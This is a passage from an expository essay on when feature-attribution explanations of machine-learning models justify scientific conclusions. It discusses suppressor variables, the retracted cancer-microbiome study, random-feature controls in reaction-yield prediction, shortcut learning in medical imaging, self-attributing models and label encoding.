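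Agreement between models does not show that an explanation is right, because they can all agree on a misleading one. In the suppressor example, $X_1 - X_2$ is the only function that predicts perfectly, so every perfect model gives $X_2$ the same negative contribution. Comparing models is therefore best used to find explanations to distrust, as one step in a series of checks.

Averaging the ten explanations did not solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues report in their main text that averaging increased SHAP's direction alignment, but in their appendix they report a significant decrease. Serious failures remained in both accounts.

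### When a conclusion about the world is justified

Freiesleben and colleagues trace much of the confusion to a failure to separate two reasons for studying a model. An *auditor* wants to know how the model behaves, including on unrealistic inputs, and compares it with an outside standard. A scientist doing *inference* trusts the model, at least provisionally, and wants to learn about the phenomenon. Their method for inference has five steps:

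1. State a precise question about how the features and the outcome are associated.
2. Check that the best possible model, together with knowledge of how the features are distributed, would answer it.
3. Choose a calculation that turns that model into the answer.
4. Apply the calculation to the trained model, using realistic data.
5. Estimate the error, both from the model's imperfections and from the limited data used in step 4.

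Step 1 alone makes the suppressor harmless, because each question about $X_2$ has a clear answer. The figures below are again for normally distributed $S$ and $N$ with variance 1.

| Question about $X_2$ | How to answer it | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it predict $Y$ on its own? | Average the predictions over cases with the same $X_2$ | No, the average is always 0 |
| Does it help once $X_1$ is known? | Compare the best models with and without it | Yes, the mean squared error falls from 0.5 to 0 |
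| Would changing the noise change $Y$? | Use an experiment or knowledge of the causes | No |

The contribution of −0.5 answers none of these. It is the amount that $X_2$ added to one prediction, relative to a baseline.

Step 2 rules out some questions because of how the model was trained. Minimising squared error makes a model estimate the average outcome, and minimising absolute error makes it estimate the median. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a feature that affects only how widely the outcome varies. The best model under squared error does not use this feature, so its permutation importance is zero even though the outcome depends on it.

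Ewald and colleagues also show that if a feature is independent of all the others among cases with the same outcome, a non-zero permutation importance establishes that the feature is associated with the outcome on its own. Suppressors break this condition because $X_1$ and $X_2$ both contain $N$, so they still rise and fall together when $Y$ is fixed. Independence among the features overall is not enough, since the two coins are independent and each has a non-zero importance despite being useless alone.

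Step 4 needs realistic data, which counts against the standard forms of SHAP and permutation importance because they can combine feature values that never occur together. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend versions that sample each missing feature conditionally on the others. These versions are becoming easier to use. *xplainfi* (2026) describes an R package that offers several of them, along with statistical tests, but warns that conditional association is much harder to estimate than association with a single feature.

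All of this concerns association. Freiesleben and colleagues list a few situations in which a model can also support a causal conclusion:

- The features do not affect one another or share causes, and they cause the outcome.
- The researcher knows enough about the causes to choose which other features to hold constant.
- The training data include interventions, and the training method favours relationships that stay the same under them.

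The second situation is the most common in observational research, and the suppressor example shows how it can go wrong. A *partial dependence plot* sets one feature to a chosen value in every case, leaves the others unchanged and averages the predictions. If the other features are the right ones to hold constant and the model is good enough, the plot shows the causal effect. For $X_2$, the plot is a straight line with slope −1, although changing the noise would not change $Y$. The plot is wrong about the causal effect because it holds $X_1$ constant, and $X_1$ is partly a result of the noise. The researcher can't learn this from the model or the attribution and has to know how the instruments work.

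Freiesleben and colleagues recommend this kind of inference mainly when the features are easy to measure and the outcome is hard to measure or lies in the future, so that the model can fill gaps in the data. They advise against using a model when researchers can calculate the same property more reliably another way. Their method also assumes that the training examples are a fair sample of the phenomenon, and it offers no protection when the model has learned a shortcut from faulty data.

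## When the model learned an artefact of the dataset

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the outcome in one dataset for reasons unrelated to the phenomenon under study. It comes from the way people collected or processed the examples, whereas correlated features and suppressors cause trouble even in clean data. If every photograph of a wolf in a dataset has snow in it, a network can recognise wolves by the snow. A faithful attribution will highlight the snow, which is associated with wolves in that dataset. Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal the shortcut, because the held-out photographs of wolves have snow in them too.

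An explanation can expose a shortcut if a reader recognises the highlighted feature as absurd, but if the feature looks reasonable, the same explanation makes the result more convincing.

### A shrimp virus in adrenal tumours

*Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (Poore et al., 2020) reported that most major cancers have their own mixture of microbes. The team used The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of DNA and RNA sequences from patients' tumours, blood and normal tissue. A sequencing machine produces short sequences called *reads*, and nearly all the reads from a tumour are human. The team took the reads that had not matched the human genome, compared them with a database of microbial genomes, and counted the matches to each genus. They then trained models on the counts from 17,625 samples. The models could distinguish 32 of 33 cancer types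 from all the others, and most were 95% to 100% accurate. The study was central to the founding of a company, Micronoma.

In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023), Gihawi, Ge and colleagues re-examined the original data and found two separate errors.

The first error inflated the bacterial read counts. Matching reads to the human genome is imperfect, so millions of human reads remained in each sample. The microbial database lacked the human genome but included thousands of unfinished bacterial genomes, some of which contained stretches of human DNA mislabelled as bacterial. The software matched human reads to those stretches and counted them as bacteria. In bladder cancer samples, Poore and colleagues had reported an average of 560,000 reads from *Streptococcus*, whereas Gihawi and colleagues found 36.

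They confirmed the cause in one bladder tumour. About 1.4 million pairs of its reads matched a database containing only *Streptococcus* genomes, and 98.1% of the matching reads were human. When the group added the human genome to the database, so that human reads could match it instead, the matches to *Streptococcus* fell to 10,792.

The near-perfect classification came from the second error, not from the wrong counts alone. This error was in *normalisation*, the adjustment of the counts to remove differences between laboratories and sequencing machines. For example, if the adjustment lowers a microbe's value by 0.2 in samples from one laboratory and by 0.5 in samples from another, a count of zero becomes −0.2 in the first and −0.5 in the second. If the second laboratory handled most of the samples of one cancer, a value of −0.5 identifies that cancer, even though nobody found the microbe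 in any sample.

The same effect occurred with *Hepandensovirus*, a virus of shrimp. In the raw data, 17,624 samples had no reads from it and one sample had two. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 samples of adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, had the value 3.078874655. Only 77 other samples had values that low. By flagging every sample at or below that value, a model could find 90% of these tumours and wrongly flag only about 0.4% of the other samples. *Hepandensovirus* was the top-ranked feature for this cancer in the version of the data that Poore and colleagues had cleaned most strictly.

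The same thing happened with other microbes. *Thiorhodospira* was the top feature for separating one type of kidney tumour from normal tissue. Of the 92 samples, 85 had no reads from it and seven (four tumours and three normal samples) had one read each, but normalisation gave the tumours and the normal tissue almost entirely separate ranges of values. *Nitrospira* ranked highly in the models for 13 cancers and came first for one kind of lung cancer.

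The rankings accurately showed what the models used, and they helped to expose the mistake. Gihawi and colleagues became suspicious because many of the models depended on microbes that nobody had reported in humans, including some known only from oceans, plants or extreme environments. In *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), Salzberg, the group's senior researcher, told Retraction Watch that a shrimp virus "makes no sense" in a human tumour.

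However, this took three years, during which other researchers cited the original paper hundreds of times. Checking whether the reported microbes were plausible would also have missed much of the error. *Streptococcus* and *Staphylococcus* both live on people, so neither looks odd in a list of microbes from human tissue, but in the bladder samples the *Streptococcus* counts were about 16,000 times too high and the *Staphylococcus* counts about 900 times too high.

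### The retraction and what followed

The original team defended their conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. They reported that models trained on the raw counts predicted about as well as those trained on normalised counts, and that only about 1% of the genomes in their databases contained human sequence. They also repeated the analysis with cleaner databases, including with the pipeline their critics used, and still found differences between cancer types.

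The comparison with raw counts suggests that normalisation was not the only source of predictive information, but the raw counts were mostly misidentified human reads, whose number could vary with how each laboratory prepared its samples. A contamination rate of 1% can also produce enormous errors, because millions of human reads can be wrongly matched to a single contaminated genome. The analyses with cleaner databases are better evidence, but they don't establish whether the differences they detect come from microbes living in tumours or from how the samples were handled.

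*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. According to the notice, which Retraction Watch reproduces, expert reviewers considered the criticism and the reply and confirmed that some findings were affected and the corresponding conclusions were no longer supported. Rob Knight, the corresponding author, accepted that the retraction was warranted but maintained that the major conclusions are true, according to *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* in Becker's Hospital Review.

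By then, at least a dozen other published studies had based findings on the faulty counts, according to *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*. One used them to predict patients' prognosis and drug response. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew that study in *Retraction Note* after they re-analysed their data with an updated method and could not reproduce the results.

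The *Comprehensive analysis* also gives new counts for 5,734 samples from 25 cancer types. Many of the old counts were more than 1,000 times too high. In ecancer's *In extensive sequencing study, scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome*, Salzberg says the group found no association with microbes for many types of cancer. Other evidence has established a few links well, such as *Helicobacter pylori* in stomach cancer and human papillomavirus in cervical cancer. *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, a recent review, still describes tumours as home to diverse microbes, but cites the 2020 paper as an example of how easily false signals arise when almost all the DNA in a sample is human.

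### Random numbers in place of chemistry

No shrimp virus gave the next case away, because the top features were exactly the kind that a chemist would expect.

The Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, which drug makers rely on heavily, uses a palladium catalyst to join a carbon atom to a nitrogen atom. It often performs poorly when a molecule contains an *isoxazole*, a five-atom ring in which nitrogen is bonded to oxygen. In *Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning*, Ahneman, Estrada and colleagues (2018) wanted to predict how much product the reaction would give with various isoxazoles present. They used a robot to run every combination of 15 starting materials (aryl and heteroaryl halides), four *ligands* (molecules that attach to the palladium), three bases and 23 isoxazole additives.

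The group described each reaction with 120 calculated properties of its ingredients, such as the electric charge on particular atoms. They trained a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 70% of the reactions. On the other 30%, its predictions accounted for 92% of the variation in yield.

They then shuffled each property in turn, retrained the model and recorded how much its error rose. Four of the five most important properties belonged to the additive. One was the C3 shift, the calculated nuclear magnetic resonance shift of one carbon atom in the ring. These four properties suggested that harmful additives attract electrons, and the group hypothesised that palladium inserts itself into the additive's nitrogen–oxygen bond instead of reacting with the intended starting material.

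To test this, the group mixed a palladium compound with two isoxazoles that had very different C3 shifts. One did not react, but the other formed a new compound within an hour, and the measurements strongly indicated that palladium had broken the nitrogen–oxygen bond. When they added an ordinary starting material as a competitor, palladium reacted with it and with the reactive isoxazole in roughly equal amounts.

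Chuang and Keiser responded with a control experiment in which they replaced the chemical properties with random numbers and retrained the same kind of model. The new model made nearly the same predictions, according to UCSF's *Training computers to think more like scientists* (2019). In *Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning”*, they concluded that the study's design could not distinguish a model that had learned chemistry from one trained only on random values.

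A small invented example shows how random numbers can work so well. Each additive gets one random number, which stays the same in every reaction that uses it.

| Additive | Random number | Yield with halide 1 | Yield with halide 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0.31 | 80% | 60% |
| Q | 0.87 | 70% | 50% |
| R | 0.12 | 20% | Held out |

The first two rows show that halide 2 lowers the yield by 20 points. The third shows that the additive with a number below 0.2 is a poison. A model can combine these facts and predict a yield of 0% for the held-out reaction without any chemical knowledge, because the random number identifies R. Shuffling the random number would make the predictions much worse, so the number would get a high importance score that is faithful to the model.

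If the model receives a real chemical property that happens to be low for R, it can use that property to identify R in the same way, and the property will also score highly. With only about two dozen additives, some property may well separate the poisons from the rest by coincidence. Zahrt, Henle and Denmark (2020) describe this as an often-overlooked problem with datasets built from every combination of a few ingredients. Models trained on such datasets tend to learn which ingredients are present instead of how their properties affect the outcome.

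### Predicting an additive the model has never seen

A random number that only identifies an additive is useless for predicting the effect of a new one. If additive T is assigned 0.50, nothing in the table indicates whether it is a poison, whereas a chemical property might. A fair test therefore compares chemical and random features on molecules absent from training.

Ahneman and colleagues had already done half of this. They trained a model on reactions with 15 additives, and its predictions for reactions with eight others accounted for 83% of the variation. But the starting materials, ligands and bases in those reactions had all appeared in the training data, so a model can predict much of the variation without any information about the new additives. The 83% needs to be compared with the score of such a model.

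Estrada, Ahneman and colleagues (2018), in *Response to Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning”*, reported that the chemical features did significantly better than the random ones on new molecules. Members of the same laboratory later ran a more thorough test. Żurański, Martinez Alvarado and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Reaction Yields via Supervised Learning*, left out all of the roughly 180 reactions for one additive, trained on the rest, predicted the missing ones, and repeated this for each of 22 additives. They credit the change of method to their exchange with Chuang and Keiser.

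The chemical features improved the predictions by 2% to 6% over random ones. The group concedes that a gain of this size does not make the model more useful for prediction, but argues that it reflects chemistry. In a second dataset, on a reaction that replaces an alcohol group with fluorine, the chemical features gave no detectable gain. Nine models performed about equally well, including one with random features and one that averaged the yields of similar reactions.

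Żurański and colleagues also replaced the features of one type of ingredient at a time with random numbers. Only randomising the additive's features made a significant difference. The name-tag explanation predicts this, because the additive was the only ingredient absent from the training data. When they randomised the additive's features individually, most had no significant effect, although those describing the C3 atom, especially the C3 shift, mattered most.

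Chuang and Keiser were therefore right that the original accuracy figures did not support a chemical interpretation of the importance scores. They did not show that the interpretation was false, and Keiser makes the same distinction in UCSF's article. The Princeton group later showed that the additive's properties have some predictive value for new molecules, but much less than the original 92% suggested.

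The laboratory experiments do not depend on the model. They establish that palladium can break the nitrogen–oxygen bond of at least one isoxazole. They are weaker evidence that breaking this bond lowers the yields, because the group used a different palladium compound and a different solvent from those in the original reactions. In follow-up experiments, Żurański and colleagues tested a compound that one additive would form if its nitrogen–oxygen bond broke, and found that it severely inhibits the reaction. They acknowledge that chemists might have found all this without a model.

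The C3 shift's high importance score also doesn't show whether larger shifts go with higher or lower yields, because a permutation score has no sign. Ahneman and colleagues describe the isoxazole that reacted with palladium as having the largest C3 shift of the additives in their test set, which would suggest that additives with large shifts do the harm. In the 2021 analysis, however, predicted yields rise once the shift exceeds 150 parts per million, and the poisons tend to be additives with a hydrogen atom on C3, most of which have shifts below that value. In that account, the harm occurs after palladium attacks, when the ring loses that hydrogen and rearranges.

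Chuang and Keiser have since argued in *Adversarial Controls for Scientific Machine Learning* that researchers should routinely run such controls.

### Beer, beans and COVID-19 in X-rays

In a photograph or an X-ray, a shortcut may have no name and no clear location. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, demonstrated this by training networks on a deliberately implausible task, predicting from knee X-rays whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans. The AUROC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

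Hill and colleagues trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients drank beer. An X-ray contains traces of who took it and who the patient was, and these can correlate with drinking even though the knee itself does not reveal it. Suppose two hospitals contribute equal numbers of patients, and 70% of the patients at the first drink beer compared with 30% at the second. A model that recognises only the hospital would have an AUROC of 0.70, because a randomly chosen drinker comes from the first hospital and a randomly chosen abstainer from the second 49% of the time, and both come from the same hospital 42% of the time, with half of those ties counted as correct. Hill and colleagues traced their networks' success to several confounding variables of this kind, and found that preprocessing the X-rays was not enough to remove the image features responsible.

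A researcher would not believe that an image of a knee can show whether someone likes beer. But if the same networks had predicted a disease with an AUROC of 0.73, the researcher might have published the result and looked for the responsible tissue in a saliency map. The map could have made one hospital's image contrast look like a sign of disease, as with a camera's tint in retinal photographs.

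This kind of mistake affected COVID-19 research early in the pandemic, when many groups trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays. Hospitals had few images of infected patients, so researchers often took the positive images from one collection and the negative ones from another. Anything that distinguished the two collections also distinguished positive images from negative ones. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks on data assembled this way. The networks' AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out images from the same collections but fell to roughly 0.7 on images from elsewhere.

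The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the letters that technicians place in the image to mark the patient's left or right side. These letters looked different in the two collections, so the maps helped to expose the shortcut. But a researcher who expected the network to work could have chosen examples that highlighted the lungs as evidence that it did. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing on images from new hospitals is not enough by itself, since a shortcut may happen to work there too.

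### Can an explanation reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects?

DeGrave and colleagues had good reason to look for shortcuts, because they knew how researchers had assembled the data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, point out that in most successful demonstrations somebody already knew or suspected what the shortcut was. They tested the harder case, in which the person reading the explanation neither knows nor suspects what the shortcut is.

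The researchers used X-rays of hands (to estimate a child's stage of bone development), X-rays of knees (to grade arthritis) and photographs of ten breeds of dog. In each dataset they planted a shortcut in the training images of a single class, for example all the children before puberty. The shortcut was either a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

To confirm that a network relied on the shortcut, they added the shortcut to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the network switched to the class that the shortcut accompanied in training. They called a network flawed if it switched more than 85% of the time and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and class.

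They first used structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, to compare saliency maps with an ideal map that highlights only the shortcut. As a rough guide, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The results below are for the hand X-rays.

| Method | Tag present, flawed network | Tag present, normal network | Blur present, flawed network |
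| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The maps highlighted the tag fairly well when a network relied on it (first column), but they also tended to highlight it when the network ignored it (second column). With the gradient on dog photographs, the normal network's maps were even slightly closer to the ideal map than the flawed network's (0.76 against 0.71). Somebody who saw a highlighted tag therefore could not safely conclude that the network was using it.

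Some of the similarity in the second column may come from the measure. If both maps are dark over most of the image, they will look alike there whatever they highlight elsewhere. This problem affects the comparison between the first two columns less, and the difference between those columns is small for most methods.

None of the methods worked for the blur, even though the flawed networks relied on it just as heavily. Zhou and colleagues had similar trouble with faint alterations. A blurred background covers a large area and has no edges to attract attention, much like a difference in contrast between images from two hospitals' X-ray machines.

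The group also considered a user who looks only at images without the shortcut. They compared the maps of flawed and normal networks on these images, reasoning that similar maps would give the user no warning. For the hand X-rays, guided backpropagation gave very similar maps (similarity 0.75). The gradient's maps differed more (0.37), but that is not much help to a real user, who has no normal network for comparison. Two normal networks trained separately might also give different maps, and a map of an image without a tag cannot point to one.

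### Concepts, training images and human readers

Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. The first, TCAV, measures how strongly a prediction depends on a *concept* that the user defines with example images, such as X-rays with a hospital tag. It detected the networks' reliance on the tag and the stripes when the group tested for them, but it struggled with the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than the saliency maps. When the group tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores did not detectably differ between flawed and normal networks. TCAV therefore works best when the user already suspects the artefact that the network relies on.

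The second method ranks the training images by how much they influenced a prediction. If a test image has a tag and most of the influential training images do too, the user may notice. But the user first has to choose a test image with a tag. A common measure of quality for these rankings is the share of influential images that belong to the same class as the test image. This measure was also misleading, because it went up for flawed networks, where every tagged training image belonged to one class.

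Finally, the group asked 200 people to judge networks that classify dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. All participants rated how likely they would be to recommend each network, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Flawed network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Flawed network, warning |
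| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants tended to reject the flawed network only if they had received both the warning and the TCAV scores.

The explanations were of some use to people who had not been warned. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, the median rating fell from 4 for the normal network to 3 for the flawed one, so something made these participants less confident. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw the influential training images gave both networks the same rating. The medians are also coarse, and people who were warned but given no explanation rated the flawed network higher than the normal one, even though they saw only predictions.

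When someone already suspects a visible shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing attributions for images that contain it, and for the class it accompanies in the training data. A scientist exploring a new dataset usually does not know which images or class to choose.

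## Models whose predictions are sums of attributed parts

In the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues, saliency maps often highlighted a hospital tag even when the network ignored it. A *self-attributing model* is meant to prevent errors of this kind by building the prediction out of scored parts. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, define it as a model of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \theta(x)_i\, h(x_{G_i}).$$

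Each $G_i$ is a *feature group*, a subset of the input features, and $x_{G_i}$ is the input restricted to that group. The function $h$ maps each $x_{G_i}$ to a number, and $\theta(x)_i$ is that number's weight. The contribution of group $i$ is $\alpha_i = \theta(x)_i\,h(x_{G_i})$.

Suppose a model of crop yield has one group for rain and soil and another for temperature. If $h$ gives 4 and 2, and the weights are 0.5 and 1.5, then the contributions are 2 and 3 and the predicted yield is 5. The attribution is faithful by construction in the sense that the model calculates the 3 for temperature as part of its prediction, so it doesn't have to be estimated separately.

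The guarantee has two limits. If $h$ is a deep network, the value of 2 for rain and soil doesn't show how the model combined them. The weights can also depend on the whole input. In the extreme case, the model has a single group containing only temperature, $h$ always returns 1, and $\theta(x)$ is the output of an ordinary black-box network that uses all the features. The formula still holds exactly, but it attributes the entire prediction to temperature, even if temperature has no effect on it.

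Writing a prediction as a sum of attributed parts also doesn't prevent mistakes about the world. The model $X_1 - X_2$, in which the second instrument only cancels noise, is already self-attributing, with one feature in each group. Its contributions are exact but can still mislead a reader about $X_2$.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for building interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes afterward. An explanation that matched a black box everywhere could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and if it agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, the user doesn't know which 10% to distrust.

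Two models can make similar predictions from different features, so even a close match between their predictions can mislead. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlations with age and criminal history. Correlation also explains why body mass index received observational Shapley credit in a model that never used it.

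An accurate explanation can also leave out too much. Rudin shows that, for one photograph of a dog, the saliency map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

I think the claim that explanations must be wrong is strongest against methods like LIME, which fit a second model to imitate the first. A gradient doesn't imitate anything, and it can be an exact answer to a narrower question. Rudin partly supports this view by suggesting the name "summaries of predictions" for many such outputs.

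Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models predict less well, at least for tables of meaningful features. Rudin cites a three-rule model that uses only age and number of past crimes, yet predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project on electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models, which led the team to correct the data and discover false assumptions about how the data had arisen. Scientists want something similar from an explanation. For images, Rudin accepts that deep learning predicts much better, but maintains that designers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy.

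The paper is mainly about high-stakes decisions and finding faults in models. A chemist who will test a suggested molecule anyway can tolerate an unfaithful explanation more easily than a defendant can.

### Three ways to choose the groups

*Neural additive models* put one feature in each group and learn a separate curve for each feature. The prediction is the sum of the curves, so plotting them all shows the whole model. A curve is more informative than a single score, and would distinguish the rainfall models A, B and C, which all got the same SHAP score.

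*BagNet* divides an image into fixed patches and adds up the evidence from each. The evidence from a patch can depend on a complicated pattern within it, but not on how that patch relates to a distant one. A model that added up evidence from stretches of DNA in the same way could express the Nanog spacing rule only if both motifs fell inside the same stretch.

FRESH, which Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, designed for text, uses a single group that differs from one document to the next:

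1. Train a first network to predict the label from the full text.
2. Score every word with any attribution method. The group tried gradients and attention weights.
3. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken passage, up to a fixed share of the text.
4. Train a new classifier on these snippets alone, and use it for the predictions.

The final classifier can't have used words it never received, even if the attribution in step 2 was unfaithful. Unfaithful attribution would lower accuracy instead. The loss of accuracy was often small. The table gives macro F1, a score averaged over the classes, where 1 is perfect.

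| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | Best version of FRESH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Topic of news articles | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Findings of clinical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Questions about a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 |

A snippet can be enough without being the only evidence. In a study by Jain and colleagues, people who read unbroken passages that FRESH had chosen from film reviews judged the sentiment correctly 92% of the time. People still managed 84% with random passages of the same length, presumably because reviewers repeat themselves.

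Jain and colleagues also concede that FRESH doesn't show why it selected a particular snippet. The first network based that choice on the entire text.

### Why single features are not enough

You and colleagues ask whether a model's contributions match what happens when features appear one set at a time. Start with every feature at zero, restore the features in a set $S$, and write $x_S$ for the result. The *insertion error* compares the change in the true function $f^*$ with the contributions of the groups that lie entirely inside $S$:

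$$\text{InsErr}(S) = \Big| f^*(x_S) - f^*(0) - \sum_{G_i \subseteq S} \alpha_i \Big|.$$

The total insertion error adds this up over every possible $S$.

The smallest case that causes trouble is $f^* = x_1x_2$ at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. Restoring either feature alone leaves the product at 0, and restoring both raises it to 1. If each feature has its own group, the total error is

$$|\alpha_1| + |\alpha_2| + |1 - \alpha_1 - \alpha_2|.$$

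The three quantities inside the bars add up to 1, so the sum of their absolute values is at least 1. The Shapley values (½, ½) reach that minimum, and so do scores of (0, 0). Input times gradient gives (1, 1), with a total of 3.

If one group contains both features and has a contribution of 1, that contribution counts only when both are present. The product is 1 in exactly those cases, so the total error is 0.

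The difficulty is that $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the other. You et al. describe this as a problem of correlated features, but the two features could be statistically independent.

Adding more features to a product does not make the error worse by this measure. If every score is zero, the only error occurs when all the features are present, so the total is 1 for any number of features. The error can be larger when products overlap. For $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$ with all three features equal to 1, the best single-feature scores are (0, 1, 0), with a total error of 2. Using two groups, $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, with a contribution of 1 each, reduces the total error to 0.

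The lower bound that You and colleagues prove covers larger versions of this function. They divide $d$ features into three equal sets and add the product of all features in the first two sets to the product of all features in the last two. Finding the single-feature scores with the smallest total error is a *linear program*, a type of optimisation problem. Each linear program has a companion problem, and any valid solution of the companion gives a lower bound on the original, which here is a total error that no choice of scores can get below.

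The theorem doesn't establish how fast the floor rises. You et al. computed the floor for 2 to 20 features and fitted the curve $4.78 + e^{1.33 + 0.198d}$, which eventually grows by about 22% with each extra feature. They present exponential growth as a conjecture.

They make a similar conjecture about *deletion error*, which removes features instead of restoring them and counts a group's contribution as lost if any of its features is removed. For a single product, a short calculation proves the growth. Averaging the scores over all reorderings of the features never raises the total, so it is enough to consider equal scores. When $d$ is even, a score of $2/d$ for each feature is optimal, and the total deletion error is $\binom{d}{d/2} - 1$, which is 1 for two features, 5 for four and 184,755 for twenty.

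These totals grow largely because the number of sets doubles with each added feature, so the growth doesn't show that predictions get steadily worse. The average deletion error over all non-empty sets falls from 0.33 with two features to 0.18 with twenty. For the overlapping products, scoring every feature zero gives a total insertion error of $2 \cdot 2^{d/3}$, which with 18 features is 128 spread over 262,144 sets.

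The proof treats the contributions as arbitrary numbers attached to one input, so it limits SHAP and every other method that scores single features just as much. It does not directly limit predictions. A model whose weights depend on the input can predict $x_1x_2$ perfectly by giving $x_1$ the weight $x_2$, but it then attributes the whole prediction to $x_1$.

A neural additive model sums one curve per feature, so it can't represent the product of two features, and its predictions suffer when the outcome depends on such an interaction. For any sum of two curves, the outputs at (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same amount as those at (0, 1) and (1, 0). For the product, the first pair adds up to 1 and the second to 0. If the outcome is whether two fair coin flips differ, the best sum of curves predicts ½ every time.

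The second theorem of You and colleagues shows that, for any polynomial, some choice of feature groups makes both the insertion and the deletion error zero. The model needs one group for each set of features that appears together in a term, and the group's contribution must equal the total value of the terms that use exactly that set. The theorem proves that such groups exist, but not that training will find them. The groups may also be uninformative, since for a product of twenty features the only group is the whole input.

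Weiqiu You and colleagues conclude that a model needs many groups of features with flexible shapes, and their model, Sum-of-Parts, learns a different set of groups for every input. But when a network chooses the groups, the choice itself can carry information.

### When the choice of features gives away the answer

In a simple example, each picture has two pixels, each black or white. The label is "different" if the pixels differ and "same" if they match. A selector looks at both pixels and passes one of them and its position to a classifier.

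| Left pixel | Right pixel | Label | Selector passes on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | Black | Same | Right, black |
| Black | White | Different | Left, black |
| White | Black | Different | Left, white |
| White | White | Same | Right, white |

The classifier can predict "different" whenever it receives the left pixel and always be right. The explanation that it used only the left pixel is true, but someone who knew only that pixel's colour would guess the label correctly half the time, no better than chance. The selector determines the label and conveys it through its choice of pixel, which is called *label encoding*.

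Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that some popular methods learn to do this. L2X and INVASE train a selector and a classifier together and reward them for accurate predictions from few features. Jethani and colleagues proved that the best solution never selects more than one feature if the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises each selected feature. With ten digits and 784 pixels, for example, the selector can reserve one pixel position for each digit.

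To detect this, they train a separate classifier on random subsets of the features, so the choice of subset carries no information about the label. Then they give it the features the selector chose. They call this test EVAL-X and use the same kind of classifier in REAL-X, their explanation method. The results below are for handwritten digits.

| Method | Accuracy with its own classifier | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
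| --- | --- | --- |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X achieved its 96.0% by selecting a single pixel, often a black one in the background. The 11.4% is about what guessing would give.

A low EVAL-X score could partly reflect an unfamiliar input. During training, each pixel is kept with probability ½, so the classifier sees around 392 pixels at a time and almost never just one. This makes the exact scores less reliable, but the criticism of L2X still holds because no single background pixel could distinguish ten digits.

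When the task was to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, L2X fell from 75.0% to 54.0%. Two radiologists also ranked the methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were sufficient for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 out of 4, and L2X came last with 3.57.

A subtler kind of encoding leaves out a feature that determines which others matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death in patients with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan is the relevant evidence, but if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin value to choose the right image, yet leave troponin out of its selection. In simulated data with a feature that played troponin's role, REAL-X always selected that feature, while the other methods selected it 24% to 62% of the time.

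### A definition of encoding and a stricter test

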